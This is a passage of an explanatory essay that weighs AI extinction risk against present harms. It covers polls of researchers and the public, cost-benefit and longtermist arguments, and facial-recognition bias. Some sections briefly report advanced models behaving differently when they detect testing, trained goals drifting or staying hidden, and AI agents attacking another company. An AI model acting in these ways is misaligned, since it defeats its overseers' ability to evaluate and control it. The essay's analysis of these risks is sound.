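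Alarm has spread at least somewhat beyond that circle. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories warned that AI's abilities might exceed people's capacity to understand or control it. But a petition records only the people who agree with it, so the signatures can't be used to estimate how many AI researchers would write "extinction" in UCL's box today.

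### Do more researchers now want to slow down?

On 7 November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. The survey is almost certainly the Cybernews poll of 1 to 9 October. Playtech reports that 39.2% of respondents wanted frontier development to slow down and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, a total of 54.9%.

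These percentages represent 56 of 102 people. Even if Cybernews had sampled at random, the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points either way, so the true share could be below half. Playtech warns that the poll does not represent a scientific consensus.

The nearest earlier figure comes from the UCL survey, which asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

| | UCL, summer 2024 | Cybernews, October 2026 |
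|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 4,260 | 103 |
| Subject | AI in general | Frontier AI |
| Less haste | About 40% disagreed with "as quickly as possible" | 54.9% wanted a slowdown or a pause |
| Other side | 29% agreed | 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace |

Support for caution appears to have risen by about 15 points, and a difference in wording suggests that the real rise was larger. People content with today's pace can reject "as quickly as possible" without wanting a slowdown, so UCL's 40% should include some people whom Cybernews would not count as favoring one.

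The difference in subject has the opposite effect, because somebody might want OpenAI to slow down and still want faster progress on software that reads X-rays. The Cybernews respondents also answered about a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when warnings of extinction were in the news, and a sample of 103 can easily contain too many people with strong feelings on the subject. The poll is weak evidence of a change in opinion, since Cybernews used a different sample and a different question. Asking a new random sample of the same kind of authors the 2024 question would provide better evidence.

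Comparing worries across the two surveys is harder still. Misalignment was the top risk for 20.4% of the Cybernews respondents, while UCL's five related categories reach at most 12.0%. But Cybernews asked people to choose from a short list of broad risks, which makes most worries look more common, while UCL sorted answers to an open question into about 50 categories.

Researchers can want slower AI development without fearing extinction. In the Cybernews poll, 54.9% of researchers wanted a slowdown or a pause, but only 20.4% named misalignment as the biggest risk, so at least a third wanted slower development while worrying more about something else. Nearly half (48.5%) expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good.

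## How does the public rank extinction against jobs, privacy and misinformation?

In some polls, most Americans say that AI could destroy humanity. But when YouGov asked Americans about a list of possible harms from technology, twice as many worried about misinformation as about the end of the human race. Very few voters name AI as one of their main political issues. These results differ largely because pollsters ask three kinds of question.

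In an agreement question, people say whether they accept a claim, such as that AI is likely to destroy humanity. This usually measures how likely they think a harm is. In a rating question, they say how much each of several risks worries them, which measures concern. In a forced choice, they pick the most important item from a list, which comes closest to measuring priority.

A voter could think AI may well wipe out humanity one day, worry a lot about that, about scams and about her job, and still vote on the cost of healthcare. She would count as alarmed in polls about how likely extinction is or how worried people are, but as indifferent in polls about which issues decide people's votes.

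### Agreeing that AI could destroy humanity

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults between 23 and 27 October 2025. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was likely to become too advanced for people to control. Of those surveyed, 58% had used an AI chatbot, and 85% of those users had found chatbots helpful.

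Seven months later the figure was much lower. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Public First then polled 2,064 US adults for the news site POLITICO between 13 and 15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%.

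Differences in wording probably explain much of the movement between these polls. If they showed a real trend, fear of AI would have halved and then more than doubled within a year. "Destroy humanity" could also describe a collapse of civilization that some people survive. POLITICO's 63% includes people who saw only a moderate risk, and without them it falls to 37%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, like the median researcher in Grace's latest survey, could reasonably tell POLITICO that the risk is moderate and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely.

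Majorities also supported drastic measures before the warnings of 2026. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% of US adults supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in 2023. Some of the survey questions asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, such as "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs", which 37% agreed with in 2021. Questions of this form can overstate support because some respondents agree with almost any statement.

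### Rating the risks one by one

Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 US adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and how concerned they were about technology's effects on other parts of life.

| Possible harm from technology | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | 84% |
| Personal privacy | 83% |
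| Children's development | 79% |
| Government surveillance | 76% |
| Radicalization and extremism | 75% |
| Political polarization | 74% |
| End of the human race | 41% |

Respondents were far less concerned about extinction than about the other harms, even though they could count nuclear weapons as well as AI as a possible cause. People who had worked in the technology industry gave similar answers, with 86% concerned about misinformation, 80% about privacy and 43% about the end of the human race.

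As in Grace's survey, concern ratings combine how likely a harm seems with how bad it would be, which makes the figures in the table harder to compare directly. Nearly everyone accepts that misinformation exists, so doubts about likelihood mainly lower the figure for extinction.

The wording matters in rating questions too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The 73% is 32 points above YouGov's 41%. Humanity can survive a threat, so Quinnipiac's wording commits respondents to much less than YouGov's does. The extinction warnings of early September also came between the two polls, and nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to them.

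The public rates job loss about as high as the threat to human survival that Quinnipiac asked about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work, while 77% worried that people could use it to stir up political chaos. Many of those concerned about job loss may be worried about other people's jobs. In a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,200 US workers, also cited in the paper, only 32% expected AI to reduce their own opportunities in the long run.

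Ratings also let respondents call everything important. An Associated Press-NORC poll published in October 2026 covered what the US government should do about AI. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this of protecting workers. Respondents did not have to say which goal should come first.

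### Making people choose

Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 US adults taken between 16 and 18 September, found a similar pattern. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others.

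Harm by people can include extinction, as in the UCL survey of researchers, so neither result means that extinction comes second. Neither question included jobs or privacy.

Other forced-choice questions compare AI with political issues in general. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), which surveyed 1,004 likely US voters from 9 to 13 July, uses a typical wording. It asked "which would you say is the biggest issue facing the country today?" Respondents chose one of 16 options, then gave a second choice. The Argument also counted voters' top two issues, and only 6% included AI among them.

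The Argument asked about extinction in the same poll. Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, nearly all (25% of the whole sample) left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2% of the sample both expected extinction and made AI a top issue, so most of the 6% who put AI in their top two must have had another reason. They may have been worried about jobs or data centers, or may have thought the chance of extinction too high even though they didn't think extinction likely.

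Gallup's March 2026 survey doesn't show how much Americans worry about AI, because it asked them to rate a fixed list of 16 worries that didn't include it. Healthcare came first. SmarterArticles takes AI's absence as a sign that Americans don't volunteer it as a concern, but Gallup chose the list and respondents could not add to it.

### Beyond the United States

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of France, Germany, Poland, Britain and the United States. Across the five countries, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about loss of control at around 60% in various polls, including Seismic's. In ratings, therefore, about as many people are concerned about loss of control as about jobs, which was also true in the Associated Press poll. Loss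 of control is much easier to imagine than extinction, and it includes failures that people would survive.

When Seismic asked about important problems in general, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. These results are pooled across countries, so they would not show a large difference between, for example, France and Poland.

Europeans may also be less worried about AI's effect on work. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Eurobarometer summary in which over 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots in the workplace positively, although 84% wanted AI managed carefully to protect workers' privacy and keep decisions transparent. The researchers also note that labor protections are generally stronger in Europe. But the question about AI and robots at work doesn't measure concern about mass unemployment or show how Europeans would rank extinction.

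### Which warnings move people?

Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, also tested which warnings about AI might get people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 people in the United States messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. There were three messages on each theme.

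Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. On average, a person saw each message about three times, alongside different ones. A message scores about zero if people pick it as most compelling and least compelling equally often, and its score rises as the "most compelling" picks outnumber the "least compelling" ones. This method avoids the main weakness of ratings because people can't call all four messages compelling.

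Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also scored well. Weapons had a modest score, and people more often chose messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall. It was last or second-last in most groups and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

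"Moved" here means that people said a message was compelling. The team wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but did not track whether anyone did either. Its focus groups give some reason to doubt that the winning theme, jobs, would lead people to act. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

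The scores are also relative, so they don't show how many people each message would persuade. Someone who finds all four messages on the screen persuasive enough to sign a petition still has to call one of them the least compelling. Existential risk could therefore come last and still persuade many people.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been around zero. The weapons theme also complicates the comparison, because weapons of mass destruction are one way AI could cause extinction. People may have disliked the existential messages more for being abstract than for their subject.

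Trippenbach and colleagues offer a different explanation, arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to dangers they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies shape reactions to AI. They have little reason to want existential risk to rank low, since they believe it is real and hope that rules prompted by more immediate harms, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, will also reduce it.

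### Did the September warnings change the order?

The message test took place almost a year before the extinction warnings of September 2026. Polls taken since the warnings show a lot of worry, but the few that can be compared with an earlier poll show only small changes.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August sample was about the same size, the three-point rise could be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. SmarterArticles claims that the September news raised belief in AI's destructiveness and cites POLITICO's 63%, but POLITICO's poll has no earlier figure to compare it with. The 53% figure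 from October 2025 came from a different pollster, which asked a different question.

Worry about ordinary harms had been growing too. In March, a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that by September about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025.

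None of these pollsters published the same ranking of AI's harms both before and after the warnings, so there is no good evidence that the order changed. The closest thing to a sign of change is the October poll, in which human control of AI tied with protecting workers. But that poll measured what people want from government rather than what worries them most, and loss of control had already scored about the same as jobs in Seismic's June 2025 ratings.

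### Low salience and small risks

Issue polls measure what people have on their minds, so AI's 6% is not evidence that the risk of extinction is small. A danger that has not yet hurt anyone will usually rank low whether its probability is 0.01% or 20%. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion in the United States. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, which protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling.

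People may also leave a danger out when they list their concerns because they feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about AI taking jobs, including his own. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which machines kill people, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

SmarterArticles describes as telling the turnout of only about 300 people at a London march in February 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever organized about AI safety. The turnout is some evidence that few people feel strongly enough to act, but it isn't evidence about what AI will do.

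POLITICO's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% don't show that the public puts extinction ahead of jobs, because respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. Some polls do include a trade-off, and most respondents still chose safety. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% thought safe and responsible development more important than staying ahead of other countries, while 23% disagreed. But those questions weighed safety against speed or national advantage, and someone who understands "safe and responsible" to mean protecting her job can choose it without thinking about extinction.

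A pollster could test priority more directly by asking whether the government should spend its next billion dollars on retraining workers or on keeping advanced AI under control. The answer would still depend on what respondents thought the money would achieve in each case. A voter who fears extinction might choose retraining because she knows what a training course is but doesn't know how anyone would control a superintelligence.

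## What is the case for putting extinction first?

Whether a government should spend its next billion dollars on retraining workers or on controlling advanced AI is a question of priority. Showing that extinction would be the worst outcome doesn't answer it. The usual case for putting extinction first has four steps, each with its own premise:

1. Extinction would be so great a loss that even a small chance of it outweighs most certain harms. The premise is that people should compare harms by multiplying probability by size.
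2. Extinction is irreversible, so nobody can learn from the first failure. The premise is that smaller failures won't teach people enough beforehand.
3. Few people work on the risk, and they have little money compared with what is at stake. The premise is that the first dollars spent on a problem do more good than later ones.
4. People can lower the risk. The premise is that at least one affordable measure works.

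Someone can accept that extinction from AI is a huge, irreversible and neglected danger and still reject putting it first, because money spent on the danger is wasted if nothing can reduce it.

### Size

The first step uses a simple formula:

Expected loss = probability of the harm × number of deaths if it happens

About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that all of them die is an expected 83 million deaths. One percent is a fairly cautious figure, since about three-quarters of the AI researchers whose answers Hanania reported gave at least that for extinction or extreme disempowerment. The expected loss is 830 times larger than that from a hypothetical fault in medical software that is certain to kill 100,000 people over the same period. But if the chance of extinction is 0.001%, a thousand times lower, the expected loss is 83,000 deaths and the software fault ranks first.

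Priority depends on a second formula:

Value of the next dollar = fall in probability that the dollar buys × number of deaths if the harm happens

The table applies it to $1 billion, again with invented figures.

| Harm | Expected deaths | What the next $1 billion does | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty software, certain | 100,000 | Halves the harm | 50,000 |
| Extinction, 1% chance | 83 million | Removes 1% of the risk | 830,000 |
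| Extinction, 0.001% chance | 83,000 | Removes 1% of the risk | 830 |
| Extinction, 1% chance | 83 million | Removes 0.01% of the risk | 8,300 |

In the last row, extinction is still by far the larger problem, but the government does more good by spending the money on fixing the software. To match that, $1 billion would have to lower the probability of extinction by about six in a million.

Anyone who puts the chance of extinction as low as 0.001% also has to allow for being wrong. Bostrom points out that the chance of a hidden flaw in an analysis can easily exceed the tiny probability the analyst arrived at. If there is a 5% chance that the analysis is flawed, and the true risk in that case is 1%, then the overall risk is about 0.05%. That is fifty times the original estimate, and it brings the expected loss back above four million deaths. This is a good reason to distrust very low estimates,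 but it is less help in choosing a better one, because the 5% and the 1% are also guesses.

### Irreversibility

No one would be left to learn from the mistakes that led to extinction. Engineers have made flying safer by investigating crashes, and a ministry can try a cheap policy against fraud, watch it fail and try another. But if the ministry waits for proof that AI can kill everyone, it will be too late to act on that proof.

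The irreversibility of extinction is also an argument for delaying advanced AI, because a government can lift a pause that turns out to be unnecessary. But people would then wait longer for cures and economic growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model of how much existential risk is worth accepting for very fast growth. *The AI Dilemma*, which summarizes and extends that model for non-economists, shows that the case for accepting high risk weakens once the model allows for growth from sources other than advanced AI.

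An obvious objection is that smaller failures will come first, and developers can learn from them. OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, for example, and nobody died. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons why such lessons may not be enough. The most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result, so a system could seem safe until it was too powerful to stop. Governments may also grow complacent after a run of success, as Rendall and colleagues think has happened with nuclear weapons. The July attack shows that some warnings arrive, but nobody knows whether they will still come early enough as systems become more capable.

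### Neglect

People tend to take the cheapest opportunities first, so a dollar usually achieves more on a problem that few others are paying to solve. One common way to combine the steps is:

Lives saved per dollar = expected loss × share of the risk removed by 1% more spending ÷ cost of 1% more spending

The three terms are importance, tractability and neglect. If the expected loss is 83 million lives and 1% more spending would remove 0.01% of the risk, that spending would prevent 8,300 expected deaths. If the world spends $100 million a year on the problem, 1% more costs $1 million, or about $120 per life. If it spends $10 billion, the figure is about $12,000 per life. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. With these figures, whether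 AI safety or bed nets would save more lives per dollar depends on how much the world already spends on AI safety.

The lower spending figure may once have been realistic. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, put spending on reducing the risk of global catastrophe from AI at less than $100 million a year, citing an estimate from 2020. Companies such as Anthropic now employ their own alignment researchers, so the figure is probably higher today. A problem can also be neglected because nobody knows what to do about it, in which case the first dollars won't achieve much.

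### Counting only people alive now

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and consider nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. They estimate that a ten-year program costing the United States less than $400 billion would cut the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation goes as follows:

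- In a world of fewer than nine billion people, each American has at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

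About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and the benefit to them alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley chose these assumptions to be conservative. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely. With that cut, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

However, the total doesn't show much about AI, because at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemize is for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest is for biological threats, and they argue that this part would pay for itself even if it only prevented pandemics about as bad as Covid-19. Applying their conservative method to the AI money alone shows that the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk of an AI catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance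 in 65,000.

That is a low bar, but clearing it makes a program worth funding without putting it first. Across the whole world, a cut of 0.1 points saves at least five million lives in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. This is very cheap by the standards of American regulation and sixteen times the price of saving a life with bed nets. To match the bed nets, the $10 billion for AI would have to cut the risk by about 0.04 points. (Nobody could spend $10 billion on bed nets at that price forever, so the comparison flatters them.)

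In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values an American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger comes within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) every year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified without giving any weight to future generations. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

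The comparison is imperfect, because Covid-19 was already killing people and governments had some idea of what would slow it. Jones's results also depend on how effective he assumes the spending is. Klement, in *preventing the terminator scenario*, reports that the recommended spending in the model is 5.9% of GDP a year if the measures remove a fifth of the risk instead of half. Jones acknowledged to Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right figure was.

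### Counting future generations

Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, also count everyone who might live later. They share Parfit's view that the death of the last 1% of humanity would be a far greater loss than the deaths of the first 99%. On Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, lowering existential risk by even one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would save 100 million lives in expectation.

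Many people don't consider extinction uniquely bad until someone prompts them to think about the future. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The view seems to appeal to people once they think about it, though the last version of the question told them to assume a good future.

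Shulman and Thornley object that the argument "overshoots". If losing the future would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. One can avoid that conclusion by holding that extinction is much worse than the deaths alone, but that preventing it doesn't justify unlimited sacrifice. One then has to say how much sacrifice it does justify, and Bostrom's multiplication can't determine that.

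The two versions may differ little in practice. Shulman and Thornley judge, without calculating the difference, that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, because extra spending soon achieves less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. The main exception they discuss is refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization, because these would save hardly anyone alive now. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for refuges, that would raise $1.65 billion a year.

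### Thorstad's corrections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones, but he objects that longtermists have miscalculated how many lives they can save.

His first correction is that existential risk recurs over time. If humanity has a chance *r* of dying out in each century, its chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting the full billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. So Bostrom's apparently tiny reduction is enormous if it has to apply to the whole billion years, and people not yet born would have to achieve nearly all of it.

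The second correction follows from what people alive today can control. If they can lower only this century's risk, their descendants still face every later one, and the gain is:

Expected lives gained = fall in this century's risk × lives per century ÷ risk in each later century

The division gives the expected length of the future. With a risk of 20% per century, for example, humanity can expect about five centuries, counting this one. The table applies Thorstad's formula to Bostrom's risk reduction of one in 100 million and his figure of one billion lives per century.

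| Risk in each later century | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|
| None for a billion years (Bostrom's figure) | 100 million |
| One in a million | About 10 million |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 50 |

Believing that every century will be dangerous weakens the longtermist case for making this one safer. This can reverse a practical recommendation. One published model estimated that a $250 billion biosecurity program would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for the best global health programs. With a 20% background risk and a benefit limited to this century, Thorstad's estimate for the biosecurity program is $35,000 to $100,000.

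His third correction is that Earth may never hold as many people as it could support. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and he cites a projection of at most 20 to 30 billion future births in total. Even at 30 billion, counting future generations would make the loss from extinction less than five times the loss of everyone alive now.

The main reply is what Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, which he associates with the philosopher Toby Ord. It holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. A longtermist doesn't have to be confident of this. If there is even a 1% chance that later risk falls to one in a million, the table's second row contributes 100,000 expected lives, 2,000 times the 50 in its last row. A small chance of a vast future population would similarly outweigh the demographers' forecast, and Thorstad himself notes that digital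 minds might multiply far more easily than people.

Thorstad answers that he and others have given reasons to doubt the hypothesis. He also argues that if longtermists overlooked three factors this large, they probably overlooked others. His corrections make it hard to defend an astronomical value with any confidence, but they don't show that the value is low, since even a small chance of a long, safe future would make it astronomical again. The corrections don't affect Shulman and Thornley's calculation for Americans already alive, which doesn't depend on later centuries.

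### Small probabilities and vast values

Relying on a small chance of a vast future invites a different objection. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save 10<sup>20</sup> lives in return. You think the chance that he can do it is one in a trillion. The expected number of lives saved is then 100 million, so it seems you should hand over the wallet. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and they use "fanaticism" to mean a willingness to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently vast one.

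Bostrom considers a future with 10<sup>52</sup> lives and gives that estimate only a 1% chance of being correct. Even then, lowering existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than saving a billion people. He presents this as something one "might" argue, and he calls his own principle of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe at best a rule of thumb.

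The objection has much less force if we count only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear seat belts. Their 1% is probably somewhat too high for AI's share, because they take it from Ord's estimate of existential risk, which includes outcomes people could survive, but even a tenth of it would match the risk from cars.

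It makes more sense to judge a funding program as a whole than grant by grant, though a critic may answer that the relevant probability is the change a particular grant makes. That change could be one in a million, but a thousand such grants might together lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. A funder who ignored every one-in-a-million effect would reject all of these grants.

The objection remains unanswered for the longtermist version. Its defenders can either accept that minute chances of enormous futures outweigh every present good or ignore probabilities below some threshold. No threshold has an obvious justification, and any threshold has the problem of the thousand grants. Thorstad mentions risk aversion as another way to resist such gambles, but it is also disputed.

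### If catastrophe is likely

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares claim that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, so their case doesn't rest on small probabilities. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarizes their reasons. They argue that AI's abilities won't stop at the human level, that the goals developers train into a system won't last once it can rewrite itself, and that engineers can't inspect what a trained neural network is planning.

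If they are right, the expected loss from building such a system is close to 8.3 billion lives. The case for putting extinction first then doesn't depend on fanaticism or on counting future generations. The dispute is over whether their premises are true. Shulman and Thornley describe an experiment relevant to the second premise. Researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right end of each level. When they moved the coin, the model kept running to the right, so it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. But this was a simple system and its mistake was easy to see, so the experiment doesn't show that a powerful AI would hide its goals or kill anyone.

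A reader can reject their near-certainty and still arrive at a probability that isn't small. Someone who gives each of the three claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 51% for all three. The probability of extinction also depends on whether anybody builds such a system and whether everyone would die if all three claims were true.

If present methods will almost certainly lead to extinction, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a little more safety research will hardly help. Yudkowsky therefore wants governments to stop anyone from training superhuman AI.

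### Does any known measure lower the risk?

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the risk above 10%, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If the people closest to the problem have no plan, the fourth step of the argument looks weak. The usual reply is that the lack of a plan is a reason to fund research, and that research only has to meet a low threshold, such as the one chance in 65,000 from Shulman and Thornley's method.

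But nobody has shown that it meets even that threshold. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points with a judgment that, of all the ways the world might be given present evidence, their program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Saeri and colleagues' panel expected mitigation to cut the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by nearly half, but that was also a judgment.

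Rendall and colleagues describe problems with several proposals. A worldwide moratorium would require countries to accept enough monitoring to verify it, and better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Developers who ignore safety can also move faster than others, so they may build superintelligence first if only careful developers slow down.

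A measure can raise the risk it was meant to lower. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States race ahead, partly so that it could spend some of its lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues think such a race would make loss of control more likely. Both sides want to avoid a misaligned superintelligence, but they recommend opposite policies. Suppose a government thinks a policy has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is only 0.002 points, a fifth of what the policy's supporters would claim. If the two chances were reversed, the policy would be expected to raise the risk.

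Joint safety research by the United States and China may be less likely to backfire, and Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if other initiatives fail. With such research, whoever deployed superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it, provided researchers had found a way by then.

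## What is the case for putting present harms first?

The case for putting extinction risk first depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure, and critics emphasize this. But some of their arguments would hold even if the probability were high. The certainty of present harms and concern for justice are reasons to help the people AI already harms, whatever one thinks about extinction. Doubts about the evidence, suspicion of the people giving the warnings, and the theory that AI is a "normal" technology are reasons to give warnings of extinction less weight. A reader can accept any one of these five arguments and reject the rest.

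### People who are certainly being harmed

Tim van Erven, the Amsterdam researcher who regretted taking part in Grace's survey, told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction hides "mundane but much more urgent issues that are happening right now". Researchers can measure several of those issues.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the face-matching software that police use to search their national database, and the results came out in December 2025. At a low match threshold, searches for people who weren't in the database returned a false match 0.04% of the time for white people and 5.5% of the time for Black people.

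London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests. Only ten alerts were false, so mistaken identity was rare. The main harm was the extent of the surveillance, with over 3,000 faces scanned for every arrest, and people disagree about how bad that is.

Harm to jobs is the least certain of the three. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found that by mid-2025 employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. But Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, denies that AI is replacing software engineers. He and his co-author Sayash Kapoor examined cases in which companies blamed AI for layoffs, and found that every company was under financial pressure. Narayanan adds that the number of human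 translators has stayed roughly stable, although software nearly matched them almost a decade ago.

A harm's certainty isn't enough reason to rank it first, because the harm may still be smaller than the expected loss from an uncertain one. But people can check whether a remedy for a present harm is working. A police force that uses facial recognition can raise the match threshold, repeat the test and see whether the gap in error rates between groups has narrowed. A funder of alignment research can't see whether the probability of extinction has fallen, so she may waste money for years without knowing it.

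A defender of the extinction-first view can reply that if a government funds only what it can measure, it will neglect every disaster that hasn't happened yet, including a pandemic worse than any on record. Like present harms, extinction would have identifiable victims, since if AI killed everyone in 2035, the dead would include nearly everyone the police software misidentified in 2025.

### Who bears the harm

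O'Donovan and colleagues complain that AI safety researchers have put speculative risks ahead of ones that are "more immediate and unequally distributed". A large majority of the AI researchers they surveyed worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others, and almost all thought regulators should consider its effects on different groups. These are opinions, but the British police tests measured one such difference, with the software returning false matches in 9.9% of searches for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Darker-skinned women also fared worst in Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 tests.

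Warnings about "humanity" can hide such differences. A shareholder in an AI company may profit from the technology, while a woman whom the police question because of a false match gets nothing in return. Many people think governments owe more to those who are badly off, but a modest extra weight for the poor changes the order of two harms only if the losses are already close. In the last section's invented comparison, a 1% chance of extinction had an expected loss 830 times that of a software fault that was certain to happen. If a government counted each victim of the fault three times because they were poor, the expected loss from extinction would still be far larger.

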